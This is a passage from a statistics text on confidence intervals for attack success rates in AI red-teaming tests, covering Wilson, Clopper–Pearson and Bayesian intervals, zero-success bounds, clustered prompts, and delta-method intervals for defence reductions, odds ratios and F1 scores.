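When $p$ is small, the number of successes approximately follows a Poisson distribution, which depends only on the expected count $np$. A test with 10,000 prompts and a true rate of 0.02% has two expected successes, the same as a test with 100 prompts and a rate of 2%. The larger test produces no successes 13.5% of the time, and the coverage of its normal interval is about 86%, slightly worse than for the smaller test. For rates near 100%, the same applies to the expected number of failures, $n(1-p)$.

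One reason for the poor approximation is skewness. A count with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.4 cannot fall more than 2 below its mean, but it can rise much further above it. A normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation is symmetric, and it puts 8% of its probability on negative counts. The Berry–Esseen theorem limits how large the error of a normal approximation can be. Let $F_n$ be the distribution function of the standardised rate $(\hat{p}-p)/\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$ and $\Phi$ that of the standard normal distribution. For yes-or-no outcomes, the theorem gives

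$$\sup_t|F_n(t)-\Phi(t)|\le C\,\frac{p^2+(1-p)^2}{\sqrt{np(1-p)}},$$

where $C$ is a constant below 0.48. With 100 prompts, the bound is about 0.05 for a true rate of 50%, 0.08 for 20% and 0.33 for 2%. The largest actual error is 0.04 at 50% and 0.18 at 2%. To get the same guarantee at 2% as 100 prompts give at 50%, a tester would need about 4,700 prompts. For small $p$ the bound is close to $C/\sqrt{np}$, so again the expected number of successes matters more than the number of prompts.

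The theorem uses the true standard error, while the normal interval uses one estimated from the same few successes. At a true rate of 2%, the true standard error is 1.4 percentage points, but the estimate is 1.0 points from a test with one success and 2.2 from a test with five. When a test's estimate of the rate is too low, its estimate of the standard error is also too low, which is why most intervals that miss the true rate fall below it.

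A further error arises because the number of successes must be a whole number. With 100 prompts, the estimated rate can be 6% or 7% but nothing in between, so coverage jumps when the true rate crosses the end of one of the 101 possible intervals. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, calculated that for $n = 100$ the normal interval has a coverage of 95.2% if the true rate is 10.6% but only 91.1% if it is 10.7%. Coverage drops because six successes, which occur about 4% of the time, give an interval that ends at 10.65% and so includes 10.6% but not 10.7%.

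Adding prompts can even reduce the coverage. For a true rate of 0.5%, Brown and colleagues found that coverage climbs slowly to 94.5% at 591 prompts, then drops to 79.2% at 592. With one success, the upper end of the interval is about $2.96/n$, which falls just below 0.5% when the 592nd prompt is added. From then on, the interval misses the true rate whenever a test has exactly one success, which happens in about 15% of tests at that size. Coverage recovers as $n$ grows, but drops again to 85.2% at 954 prompts and is still only 89.8% at 1,876. The problem also occurs in milder form when successes are more common. At a true rate of 20%, coverage is 94.6% with 30 prompts and 92.8% with 98.

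Many textbooks advise using the normal interval only if $np$ and $n(1-p)$ are both at least 5, or at least 10. Brown and colleagues showed that neither threshold is enough. Even in the limit of very large samples, coverage can be as low as 87.0% with the first threshold and 90.5% with the second. A tester can't check the rule, because it depends on the unknown $p$.

### Four other intervals

Several intervals avoid most of these problems and need only the number of successes $x$ and the number of prompts $n$. Below, $z$ is 1.96.

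The Wilson interval changes one step in the derivation of the normal interval. It contains every candidate rate $p$ that lies within 1.96 standard errors of $\hat{p}$, but it computes the standard error from the candidate, as $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, instead of from $\hat{p}$. Squaring both sides gives a quadratic inequality in $p$, with the solution

$$\frac{x+z^2/2}{n+z^2}\pm\frac{z\sqrt{n}}{n+z^2}\sqrt{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})+\frac{z^2}{4n}}.$$

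The centre lies between $\hat{p}$ and 50%, and the width stays positive even when $x = 0$.

The statisticians Alan Agresti and Brent Coull proposed a simpler version with the same centre. Let $\tilde{n} = n+z^2$ and $\tilde{p} = (x+z^2/2)/\tilde{n}$. The Agresti–Coull interval is

$$\tilde{p}\pm z\sqrt{\frac{\tilde{p}(1-\tilde{p})}{\tilde{n}}}.$$

Since $z^2$ is about 4, this amounts to adding two successes and two failures to the data and then computing the ordinary normal interval.

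The Clopper–Pearson interval uses the binomial distribution directly, with no normal approximation. Its lower end is the rate at which $x$ or more successes would have a probability of 2.5%, and its upper end is the rate at which $x$ or fewer would. If $B(q;a,b)$ is the $q$ quantile of the beta distribution with parameters $a$ and $b$, the interval runs from

$$B(0.025;\,x,\,n-x+1)\quad\text{to}\quad B(0.975;\,x+1,\,n-x),$$

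with a lower end of 0 if $x = 0$ and an upper end of 1 if $x = n$. Its coverage is at least 95% for every true rate and sample size, which none of the other intervals can guarantee.

The fourth is a Bayesian credible interval. If the tester's prior treats every rate between 0 and 1 as equally plausible, the distribution of $p$ after seeing the data is a beta distribution with parameters $x+1$ and $n-x+1$. The middle 95% of it runs from

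$$B(0.025;\,x+1,\,n-x+1)\quad\text{to}\quad B(0.975;\,x+1,\,n-x+1).$$

This interval always lies inside the Clopper–Pearson interval.

The choice matters far more for two successes in 100 prompts than for the earlier example of 30 in 150.

| Method | 2 of 100 | 30 of 150 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | −0.7% to 4.7% | 13.6% to 26.4% |
| Wilson | 0.6% to 7.0% | 14.4% to 27.1% |
| Agresti–Coull | 0.1% to 7.4% | 14.3% to 27.2% |
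| Clopper–Pearson | 0.2% to 7.0% | 13.9% to 27.3% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 0.6% to 7.0% | 14.4% to 27.1% |

With 30 successes, no two methods differ by more than one percentage point at either end. With two successes, the upper end of the normal interval is more than two percentage points below the others, so a tester who used it might wrongly rule out a true rate of 6%.

The coverage formula gives the following exact results for 100 prompts.

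| True rate | Normal | Wilson | Agresti–Coull | Clopper–Pearson | Bayesian, uniform prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63.3% | 92.1% | 98.2% | 98.2% | 92.1% |
| 2% | 86.6% | 94.9% | 98.5% | 98.5% | 94.9% |
| 5% | 87.7% | 96.6% | 96.6% | 98.3% | 96.6% |
| 10% | 93.2% | 93.6% | 97.2% | 95.6% | 93.6% |

The coverage of the Wilson and Bayesian intervals stays fairly close to 95%, sometimes a little below it. The Clopper–Pearson interval is usually wider than it needs to be, and Brown and colleagues call it "wastefully conservative". They recommend it only to people who insist on at least 95% coverage in every case. A developer who wants to certify that a rate is below some limit may reasonably insist on that.

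For up to 40 observations, Brown and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or the Jeffreys interval, a Bayesian interval whose prior gives more weight to rates near 0 and 1. For larger samples they recommend the Agresti–Coull interval because it is the easiest to explain and performs about as well. However, Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2002) showed in *Confidence Intervals for a binomial proportion and asymptotic expansions* that the Agresti–Coull interval is on average the widest of the alternatives they studied. In a published comment on the 2001 paper, Agresti and Coull preferred the Wilson interval for statistical practice and their own for teaching.

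The Wilson interval's coverage drops at extremely low success rates. When the true rate is just under $0.18/n$, or about 0.09% for 200 prompts, coverage is roughly 84%, because a single success puts the lower end of the interval above the true rate. Brown and colleagues fix this by lowering that end to $0.051/n$ when $x = 1$, and they make similar changes for two or three successes. The upper end, which matters more for most safety claims, stays the same.

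### When no attack succeeds

Suppose all 200 attacks in a test fail. The estimated rate is 0% and the normal interval has zero width, but the true rate could easily be 0.5%, in which case 37% of such tests would find no successes. The tester can still work out which rates are too high to be plausible. The probability of no successes is $(1-p)^n$, and setting it to 5% gives a one-sided 95% upper bound:

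$$p_{\text{upper}}=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

The approximation is called the rule of three, and it works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. For 200 prompts, the exact bound is 1.49% and the rule gives 1.5%.

The two-sided Clopper–Pearson interval runs from 0% to 1.8%. Its upper end is higher than the one-sided bound because a two-sided interval allows a 2.5% chance of error on each side, so 0.025 replaces 0.05 in the formula and the approximation becomes $3.7/n$. The one-sided bound suits a tester who decided before the test to report only an upper limit. If the tester plans a two-sided interval but switches to the one-sided bound whenever no attack succeeds, coverage can fall below 95%. At a true rate of 1.5%, for example, it is 94.0%.

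The other methods give similar upper ends for 0 out of 200: 1.9% for Wilson, 2.3% for Agresti–Coull and 1.8% for the Bayesian interval with a uniform prior. But the lower end of the Bayesian interval is 0.013%, because it leaves out 2.5% of the probability on each side even when zero is the most likely rate. If the true rate is below 0.013%, the interval never contains it, so its coverage is zero. A tester can avoid this by starting the interval at zero whenever $x = 0$, as Brown and colleagues do for the Jeffreys interval.

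The rule of three also helps with planning. To show with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 1%, a tester needs 299 independent prompts without a success. To show that it is below 0.1%, the tester needs 2,995. One success in 200 prompts, instead of none, raises the one-sided upper bound from 1.5% to 2.35%.

All of these figures assume independent outcomes. If the 200 failures came from ten attempts on each of 20 prompts, they are much weaker evidence about a wider population of prompts. In the extreme case where all attempts on a prompt have the same outcome, the test has only 20 independent observations, and the upper bound is 14%. Clustered standard errors don't help, because they are also zero when there are no successes and so no variation between prompts. The tester also can't estimate the intraclass correlation $\rho$ from these data and has to take it from an earlier test. With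 $\rho = 0.5$, the design effect is 5.5, and the 200 attempts are equivalent to about 36 independent ones. Putting 36 into the formula gives a rough upper bound of 8%.

### Simulations of small language model tests

The classical results apply to any yes-or-no data. For tests of language models, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that intervals based on the central limit theorem (CLT) are usually too narrow when the test is small. On a tool-use test with 20 questions, for example, some of the models' CLT intervals had zero width and others extended past 0% or 100%.

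Measuring coverage requires data with a known true rate, so they simulated the data. In the main experiment they drew 100 true rates at random, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. For each rate they generated 200 datasets at each of four sizes ($n$ = 3, 10, 30 and 100), or 80,000 in all. They computed several kinds of interval for each dataset, at 100 confidence levels from 80% to 99.5%, and counted how often the intervals contained the true rate.

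For a single model with independent questions, the normal interval contained the true rate less often than intended at every sample size. At $n = 100$, its 95% intervals contained the true rate 92.5% of the time. This shortfall is moderate, equivalent to using a multiplier of 1.78 instead of 1.96. But the 92.5% is an average over true rates from 0 to 100%, and only about a tenth of those lie within five percentage points of either end. Coverage can be worse for a well-defended model, as the exact calculation for a true rate of 2% shows. The Wilson interval and the Bayesian interval with a uniform prior had close to the intended coverage at all four sizes, while the Clopper–Pearson interval was too wide.

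Bowyer and colleagues also simulated clustered questions, drawing each cluster's success rate from a beta distribution with parameters $dp$ and $d(1-p)$. A smaller $d$ makes the clusters differ more, and the intraclass correlation is $1/(1+d)$. Given how they drew $d$, the correlation averages about 0.6, similar to the 0.62 between repeated runs of one attack in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*. Every cluster held five questions, and the number of clusters ranged from 2 to 60, according to the figure labels in their preprint.

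Clustered standard errors gave too little coverage in the smaller of these datasets. So did the Wilson and Clopper–Pearson intervals, which handle rare successes but assume that outcomes are independent. Only a Bayesian model that included the clusters had the right coverage at every size. This last method draws 10,000 combinations of an overall rate and a value of $d$ from the prior, weights each combination by how well it explains the observed successes per cluster, and uses the middle 95% of the weighted rates as the interval.

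Bowyer and colleagues write that they know of no readily available non-Bayesian method for such data, but survey statisticians have a rough one. They put the effective sample size into the Wilson or Clopper–Pearson formula, as in the example of 200 failed attacks. The resulting interval is only as reliable as the estimate of $\rho$.

The simulations of two models on the same questions drew a true rate for each model and a usually positive correlation between their outcomes. The paired normal interval again had too little coverage when $n$ was small, and a Bayesian model of the pairs did better. A paired test depends on the prompts where the models disagree, which can be few even in a large test set. Suppose that out of 200 prompts, five succeed only on model A and none only on model B. The normal interval for the difference runs from 0.3 to 4.7 points, which excludes zero. But if the models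 were equally vulnerable, each disagreement would be equally likely to go either way, and all five would go the same way 6.25% of the time. The difference is therefore not significant at the 5% level in an exact test.

A larger multiplier from Student's t distribution does not solve the problem. When Bowyer and colleagues tried it for the difference between two independent models, coverage improved, but with very few questions the intervals were more than 100 percentage points wide. A t multiplier also leaves a zero-width interval unchanged.

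### How far the simulations support the Bayesian intervals

The Bayesian intervals had an advantage in these experiments because the simulated rates came from the same distribution that the intervals used as their prior. If the true rate comes from the prior, a 95% credible interval has a 95% probability of containing it given any dataset, so average coverage is also 95%, whatever the sample size. The same holds for the clustered and paired experiments, in which the Bayesian models also matched the process that generated the data. Good average coverage in the main results therefore confirms that the calculations are correct, but it does not show how the intervals would perform on a real model, whose true rate was not drawn from a uniform distribution. The poor results for the normal interval do not depend on this advantage.

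In an appendix, Bowyer and colleagues ran a fairer test, keeping the uniform prior for the intervals but drawing the true rates from distributions concentrated around 17%, 50% or 83%. With few questions, the Bayesian intervals for a single model were too wide, but this error shrank quickly as the number of questions grew. Their coverage was generally no lower than that of the normal intervals. Simulations with the true rate fixed at 50%, 80% or 95%, using 3,000 datasets for each, gave similar results. In paired comparisons, the two methods performed about equally well when the models had the same rate, and the Bayesian intervals were more reliable when the rates differed.

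These checks support the Bayesian intervals as a safe choice for small tests, but they leave two gaps that matter for attacks. First, the fixed-rate simulations did not include attack success rates of 1% or 2%. Their most extreme rate was 95%, which by symmetry is equivalent to 5%. The exact coverage table fills this gap for a single rate, and there the Wilson interval does just as well without a prior. Second, the simulations of clustered data drew the strength of the clustering from the distribution that the Bayesian model assumes, even when the overall rate was fixed. They therefore don't show how well the model works when attempts on one prompt are much more or less alike than the model assumes, and with only a few clusters the data can do little to correct a wrong assumption.

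Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson or Bayesian interval for a single rate, and Bayesian intervals for clustered data and comparisons. When comparing two models on the same questions, they prefer the paired interval but consider the simpler unpaired one reasonable. The Python library SciPy can compute the Wilson and Clopper–Pearson intervals, and the Bayesian interval for a single rate takes a line or two of code.

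### How many prompts are enough

Miller recommends standard errors from the central limit theorem as the default for language model tests, which seems to contradict the title of the paper by Bowyer and colleagues. The disagreement is mostly about sample size. Miller bases the recommendation on tests with "a large number of questions", and Bowyer and colleagues accept that the normal interval works well with thousands. They reject a fixed threshold above which it becomes safe, since that depends on the case. They still argue for other methods because these are about as easy to apply and no worse in large samples.

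HumanEval, the programming test with 164 questions, falls in the disputed range. If a model answers 137 of them correctly, the normal interval runs from 77.9% to 89.2% and the Wilson interval from 77.1% to 88.4%. These differ by less than a percentage point at each end, so the choice hardly matters. If an attack test of the same size produces three successes, the normal interval runs from −0.2% to 3.9% and the Wilson interval from 0.6% to 5.2%. Both tests have 164 outcomes, but the rarer outcome occurs 27 times in the first and only three times in the second.

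Even thousands of prompts can be too few for the normal interval if the defence is good. At a true attack success rate of 0.5%, 1,876 prompts give about nine expected successes, and the normal interval contains the true rate only 89.8% of the time. For a single rate with independent outcomes, there is little reason to prefer the normal interval at any sample size, because the Wilson interval uses the same two numbers and gives nearly the same result whenever the normal interval is accurate.

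## The delta method for ratios and other functions of a rate

Papers on attacks often report numbers computed from success rates instead of the rates themselves. For example, a paper might report that a defence cuts the attack success rate by 75%, or that an attacker with 50 attempts has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. Neither number is an average of yes-or-no outcomes, so the normal and Wilson intervals do not apply to it directly. The delta method converts the standard error of a rate into an approximate standard error for a quantity computed from that rate.

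### Replacing a curve with a straight line

Suppose that $\sqrt{n}(\hat{p}-p)$ approaches a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance $\sigma^2$, as the central limit theorem guarantees for a success rate. Let $g$ be a function with a nonzero derivative at $p$. Then $\sqrt{n}\,[g(\hat{p})-g(p)]$ approaches a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance $g'(p)^2\sigma^2$. In practice, this means that

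$$\mathrm{SE}\bigl(g(\hat{p})\bigr)\approx|g'(\hat{p})|\;\mathrm{SE}(\hat{p}).$$

The derivation uses a first-order Taylor expansion, which replaces the curve $g$ with its tangent line at the true rate:

$$g(\hat{p})-g(p)=g'(p)(\hat{p}-p)+\text{remainder}.$$

When multiplied by $\sqrt{n}$, the first term on the right is a constant times an approximately normal quantity, so it is approximately normal too. For a smooth function, the remainder is roughly proportional to $(\hat{p}-p)^2$. It shrinks like $1/n$, so it still goes to zero as $n$ grows when multiplied by $\sqrt{n}$.

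In the earlier test with 30 successes in 150 prompts, the estimated odds of success, $p/(1-p)$, are 0.20/0.80, or 0.25. The derivative is $1/(1-p)^2$, or 1.56, and the standard error of the rate is 0.033, so the standard error of the odds is 0.051. The 95% interval runs from 0.15 to 0.35. Converting the two ends of the normal interval for the rate (13.6% and 26.4%) into odds gives 0.16 and 0.36. The intervals differ slightly because the odds are a slightly curved function of the rate over that range.

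Deng, Knoblich and Lu (2018), in *Applying the Delta Method in Metric Analytics*, a guide based on Microsoft's system for online experiments, write that the method works for "any continuous transformation". That is too generous, because their own derivation uses a derivative. The absolute difference between two success rates is continuous, for example, but it has a corner where the rates are equal, and no single straight line fits a corner. (The highest of several rates has the same problem, which matters for optimised attacks.)

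The delta method also requires a nonzero derivative. For example, two independent attempts that each succeed with probability $p$ have different outcomes with probability $2p(1-p)$, which peaks at $p = 50\%$. If 50 of 100 attempts succeed, the estimate of this probability is 50% and the derivative is zero, so the delta method gives an interval of zero width. The estimate does vary between tests, but only downwards from the peak and by amounts that shrink like $1/n$. With a true success rate of 50% and 100 attempts, the estimate falls between about 48% and 50% in 95% of tests. The second-order term of the Taylor expansion describes this variation, which has the shape of a chi-squared distribution instead of a normal one.

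Finally, the estimate has to be close enough to the true value that the function is nearly a straight line between them. The theorem guarantees this only in the limit of large samples, so testers have to check it for their own sample size.

### Several estimates at once

For a function of two estimates, $\hat{a}$ and $\hat{b}$, the tangent line becomes a tangent plane. If $g_a$ and $g_b$ are the partial derivatives, then

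$$\mathrm{Var}\bigl(g(\hat{a},\hat{b})\bigr)\approx g_a^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\hat{a})+g_b^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\hat{b})+2g_ag_b\,\mathrm{Cov}(\hat{a},\hat{b}).$$

With more estimates, there is one variance term for each and one covariance term for each pair. For a ratio $\hat{R}=\bar{x}/\bar{y}$ of two averages over the same $n$ inputs, the formula becomes

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat{R})\approx\frac{s_x^2-2\hat{R}\,s_{xy}+\hat{R}^2s_y^2}{n\,\bar{y}^2},$$

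where $s_x^2$ and $s_y^2$ are the sample variances and $s_{xy}$ is the sample covariance. The covariance is easy to forget. *The Delta-Method and Influence Function in Medical Statistics* (2022), a tutorial with computer code, applies this formula to 1,000 simulated pairs of correlated measurements and gets a ratio of 0.754 with a standard error of 0.0105. With the means and variances used in that simulation, leaving out the covariance would make the standard error about 13% too large.

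The attack success rate among correctly classified images is a ratio of this kind. In the earlier example, a classifier labels 900 of 1,000 images correctly, and the attack then makes it mislabel 270 of those. Let $y_i = 1$ if the classifier gets image $i$ right without an attack, and $x_i = 1$ if it gets the image right and the attack then succeeds. The ratio is 0.27/0.90, or 30%. The variances are 0.1971 and 0.09, the covariance is $0.27-0.27\times0.90=0.027$, and

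$$\mathrm{SE}(\hat{R})=\sqrt{\frac{0.1971-0.6\times0.027+0.09\times0.09}{1000\times0.81}}=0.0153.$$

Treating the 900 images as the sample gives a standard error of $\sqrt{0.3\times0.7/900}$, which is also 0.0153. The two methods agree exactly for any such share of a subgroup when the images are independent. The 95% interval runs from 27.0% to 33.0%.

The tangent plane shows why the two calculations agree. It turns the ratio into an average of one value per image, $(x_i-\hat{R}y_i)/\bar{y}$, and the standard error of the ratio is the standard error of that average. The value is 0.78 for images on which the attack succeeds and −0.33 for images that survive it. It is zero for the 100 images that the classifier got wrong before the attack, so they add nothing to the variance.

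If the 1,000 images are frames from 50 videos, the shortcut with 900 images no longer works, but the tester can still compute a clustered standard error from the one-value-per-image form. When prompts have different numbers of attempts, total successes and total attempts both depend on which prompts the tester drew. The delta method for their ratio then gives exactly the clustered formula from the section on the central limit theorem.

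Papers often report clean accuracy and attack success rate separately, and a reader may want an interval for robust accuracy, which is $0.9\times0.7$, or 63%. Here the covariance is zero, because the expected success rate is the same however many images the classifier happens to get right. The standard errors of the two factors are 0.95 and 1.53 points, so the standard error of the product is

$$\sqrt{0.7^2\times0.95^2+0.9^2\times1.53^2}=1.53\text{ points}.$$

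Counting the 630 surviving images out of 1,000 directly gives the same result.

### How much a defence reduces success

Suppose an attack succeeds on 80 of 200 prompts without a defence and on 20 of another 200 prompts with it. The attack success rate falls from 40% to 10%. The defended rate is 0.25 times the undefended rate, a relative reduction of 75%.

The usual approach is to apply the delta method to the logarithm of the ratio. The derivative of $\log p$ is $1/p$, so the variance of $\log\hat{p}$ is about $(1-p)/(np)$. The logarithm turns the ratio into a difference, and because the two samples are independent, the variances add:

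$$\mathrm{SE}(\log\hat{R})=\sqrt{\frac{1-0.1}{20}+\frac{1-0.4}{80}}=0.229.$$

Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors from the log ratio and exponentiating gives a ratio between 0.16 and 0.39, so the reduction is between 61% and 84%. Without the logarithm, the standard error of the ratio is $0.25\times0.229$, or 0.057, and the interval for the reduction is 64% to 86%.

A third option, Fieller's interval, does not approximate the ratio. It contains every ratio $r$ for which $\hat{p}_{\text{defended}}-r\,\hat{p}_{\text{undefended}}$ lies within 1.96 standard errors of zero. In this example it runs from 63% to 86%. Deng and colleagues prefer the delta method because it is simpler and nearly as accurate in large samples. In their simulations with true rates of 50% and 60%, the untransformed delta interval for the relative change had coverage of 94.0% with 20 observations per group and 95.0%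 with 2,000. Fieller's interval had coverage of 95.4% and 95.0%. Those true rates are far from zero, so the simulations provide little evidence about defences that stop nearly every attack.

The choice of scale matters more when successes are rarer. If three of the 200 attacks got past the defence, the estimated reduction would be 96%. The untransformed interval would run from 92.0% to 100.5%, which includes impossible values above 100%. The log-scale interval would run from 88% to 99%. It is symmetric on the log scale, so it extends further below the estimate than above it, which allows for the skewness of small counts.

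A relative reduction also doesn't show how many successes it is based on. If the rates were 4% and 1% instead of 40% and 10%, the reduction would still be 75%, but it would be based on counts of eight and two successes. The log-scale interval would then run from a 95% reduction to a 16% *increase*. Its width depends mostly on the smaller of the two success counts.

Testers usually try both versions of a model on the same prompts. The covariance then reduces the variance, and the formula becomes very simple. If $b+c$ is the number of prompts on which the two versions have different outcomes, and $x_A$ and $x_B$ are the two success counts,

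$$\mathrm{SE}(\log\hat{R})=\sqrt{\frac{b+c}{x_A\,x_B}}.$$

If 18 of the 20 prompts that succeed against the defence also succeed without it, the outcomes differ on $62+2=64$ prompts. The standard error falls from 0.229 to 0.200, and the interval for the reduction runs from 63% to 83%.

### Zero counts and small denominators

If no attack gets past the defence, the logarithm of the ratio is undefined. The untransformed method still produces an interval, but it has zero width at a 100% reduction, for the same reason that the normal interval has zero width when there are no successes.

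A common fix is to add 0.5 to each count of successes and failures. If 0 of 200 attacks succeed against the defended model and 80 of 200 succeed against the undefended one, the log-scale interval for the reduction then runs from 90% to 99.96%, but the upper end depends heavily on the arbitrary 0.5. A safer approach combines two exact one-sided 97.5% bounds, which here are an upper bound of 1.83% for the defended rate and a lower bound of about 33% for the undefended rate. Each bound fails at most 2.5% of the time, so the tester can state with at least 95% confidence that the reduction is 94% or more.

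Small denominators cause different problems. If an attack's true success rate without a defence is 2%, a test with 200 prompts produces no successes 1.8% of the time, which makes the ratio undefined. Much more often, the denominator is close to zero, and a small error in it changes the ratio greatly.

Derumigny, Girard and Guyonvarch (2019), in *On the construction of confidence intervals for ratios of expectations*, measured the effect by simulating ratios of two independent averages. Each observation had a standard deviation of 1, and the true denominator ranged from 0.01 to 0.75. With a denominator of 0.01, the delta interval's coverage came close to 95% only with more than 300,000 observations. At that sample size, the denominator is about 5.5 standard errors from zero. They also proved that if the denominator stays within a few standard errors of zero as the sample grows, the error of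 the ratio does not become normally distributed. In some cases it approaches a Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with such heavy tails that it has no mean.

Derumigny and colleagues suggest a rule of thumb for judging whether a delta interval is trustworthy. For a given sample size, they can construct intervals for a ratio with guaranteed coverage up to a certain confidence level, and the rule is based on that level. With sample values in place of the unknown quantities, a 95% interval passes if the denominator is more than $\sqrt{40}$, or about 6.3, standard errors from zero. If the denominator is a success rate $p$, this requires more than about $40(1-p)$ successes. The undefended model, with 80 successes at a rate of 40%, passes because it needs only 24. A model with eight successes at a rate of 4% fails because it needs about 38. The rule is conservative, so an interval that fails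 may still be accurate, but failing is a reason to use another method.

Fieller's interval shows more clearly when the data provide little information about the ratio. If the denominator is within 1.96 standard errors of zero, the set of plausible ratios is unbounded on at least one side.

### Fifty attempts at a constant rate

Suppose that 10 of 500 independent attempts succeed, an estimated rate of 2%, and that every attempt on every prompt has the same chance of success. (Real prompts differ in vulnerability, which changes the answer considerably, as the next section explains.) The chance of at least one success in 50 attempts is

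$$g(p)=1-(1-p)^{50},$$

and the plug-in estimate is 64%. The derivative is $50(1-p)^{49}$, or 18.6 at 2%. An error of one percentage point in the rate therefore becomes an error of almost 19 points in the result. The standard error of the rate is 0.63 points, so the standard error of $g(\hat{p})$ is 11.6 points, and the delta interval runs from 41% to 86%.

A better method in this case needs no derivative. Because $g$ increases with $p$, the tester can compute an interval for $p$ and apply $g$ to both ends. For 10 successes in 500 trials, the Wilson interval for $p$ is 1.09% to 3.64%, which gives an interval for $g(p)$ of 42% to 84%. The new interval contains $g(p)$ exactly when the Wilson interval contains $p$, so both have the same coverage.

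The two intervals look similar but differ in coverage. At a true rate of 2%, the delta interval contains the true value of 64% when the test produces 5 to 15 successes, which happens 92.5% of the time. The transformed Wilson interval contains it when the test produces 4 to 16 successes, which happens 96.4% of the time.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, also transform endpoints when they predict success over many attempts. They compute a normal interval for one parameter of their model and put both ends into the prediction formula. Transforming endpoints preserves coverage, so the result is only as reliable as the original interval. The formula also uses a success rate measured with fewer attempts, which they treat as exact. The delta method for two estimates could account for the uncertainty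 in both.

Transforming the endpoints of an interval works only when the function depends on a single estimate and always rises or always falls with it. For a ratio of two rates, dividing the ends of one interval by the opposite ends of the other usually gives too wide an interval, because both estimates are unlikely to be off in the worst direction at once.

**Bias from curvature.** The second-order term of the Taylor expansion also shows that a plug-in estimate can be wrong on average, even when $\hat{p}$ is not:

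$$\mathrm{E}[g(\hat{p})]\approx g(p)+\tfrac{1}{2}g''(p)\,\mathrm{Var}(\hat{p}).$$

The function for 50 attempts bends downwards, so overestimating $p$ raises it by less than underestimating $p$ by the same amount lowers it. At a true rate of 2% with 500 attempts, the bias is −1.8 points, so estimates from repeated tests would average about 62% instead of 64%. This bias is small compared with the standard error of 11.6 points. It matters even less in larger tests, because bias shrinks like $1/n$ and the standard error only like $1/\sqrt{n}$.

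The same term gives a quick check on the straight-line approximation. At the end of a 95% interval, the bend in the curve changes the result by a fraction of about

$$\frac{|g''(\hat{p})|\times1.96\,\mathrm{SE}(\hat{p})}{2\,|g'(\hat{p})|}$$

of the interval's half-width. This is 8% for the odds in the first example and 31% for the 50 attempts, so a tester should trust the delta interval less in the second case.

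The plug-in estimate of a ratio of two independent rates is biased upwards, because underestimating the denominator raises the ratio by more than an equal overestimate lowers it. For the defence that cuts success from 40% to 10%, the bias is 0.002 on a ratio of 0.25. Deng and colleagues recommend correcting for it, but their printed algorithm adds the correction term to the estimate, when the term should be subtracted.

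### Log-odds for a single rate

A transformation can also improve the interval for an ordinary success rate. The log-odds, $\log[p/(1-p)]$, can take any value from minus to plus infinity, so an interval on that scale always converts back to rates between 0% and 100%. The derivative is $1/[p(1-p)]$, and the delta method gives

$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{x}+\frac{1}{n-x}}$$

for $x$ successes in $n$ prompts. With two successes in 100, the log-odds are −3.89 with a standard error of 0.71, and the interval converts back to 0.5% to 7.6%. The normal interval ran from −0.7% to 4.7% and the Wilson interval from 0.6% to 7.0%.

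The formula fails if $x$ is 0 or $n$, but the tester can add 0.5 to both counts in those cases. With 100 prompts and a true rate of 2%, the log-odds interval then has an exact coverage of 94.9%, the same as the Wilson interval, compared with 86.6% for the normal interval. The Wilson interval is simpler for a single rate because it doesn't need this correction, but the log-odds scale is more useful for comparing two rates.

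### The dispute over odds ratios and F1 scores

An odds ratio is the odds of success in one group divided by the odds in another. The delta method gives a large-sample interval for it, because the two success rates are averages, which the central limit theorem covers, and the odds ratio is a smooth function of them as long as neither true rate is 0% or 100%. In a March 2025 preprint of their paper against normal intervals in small tests, Bowyer and colleagues write that the theorem guarantees a normal limit for the difference between two success rates, but that "it does not extend to their ratio or odds ratio". This is true of the theorem alone, because an odds ratio is not an average, but the delta method extends the normal limit to it. The conference version of the paper adds that the theorem also holds for several averages at once, which is the starting point for the delta method.

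The variance of the log odds ratio is the sum of the reciprocals of the four counts. For the defence example, the odds are 20/180 with the defence and 80/120 without it, so the odds ratio is 0.17. The standard error of its logarithm is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{20}+\frac{1}{180}+\frac{1}{80}+\frac{1}{120}}=0.276,$$

and the 95% interval runs from 0.10 to 0.29. (The odds ratio of 0.17 is lower than the ratio of the two rates, 0.25, so a reader who mistakes one for the other will overestimate the defence.)

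The preprint makes a similar claim about the F1 score, a common measure of how well a filter detects attacks. Precision is the share of flagged prompts that really are attacks, recall is the share of attacks that the filter flags, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. With TP attacks flagged, FP harmless prompts flagged and FN attacks missed,

$$F_1=\frac{2\,\mathrm{TP}}{2\,\mathrm{TP}+\mathrm{FP}+\mathrm{FN}}.$$

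Takahashi, Yamamoto and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence interval for micro-averaged F1 and macro-averaged F1 scores*, used the delta method to derive intervals for classifiers with several classes, and published the code. These intervals already existed when Bowyer and colleagues called the central limit theorem "not applicable" to F1 and wrote that they knew of no readily available non-Bayesian interval for it. *Comparing supervised machine learning and large language models in title-abstract screening* computed such intervals with an existing Python library.

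Lam, Gopal and Qian (2023), in *Confidence Intervals for the F1 Score*, show that the case with two classes reduces to a single proportion. Let $\nu$ be the number of prompts that are attacks, flagged or both, and let $F^*=\mathrm{TP}/\nu$. Then $F_1=2F^*/(1+F^*)$, and the delta method gives

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat{F}_1)\approx\frac{F_1(1-F_1)(2-F_1)^2}{2\nu}.$$

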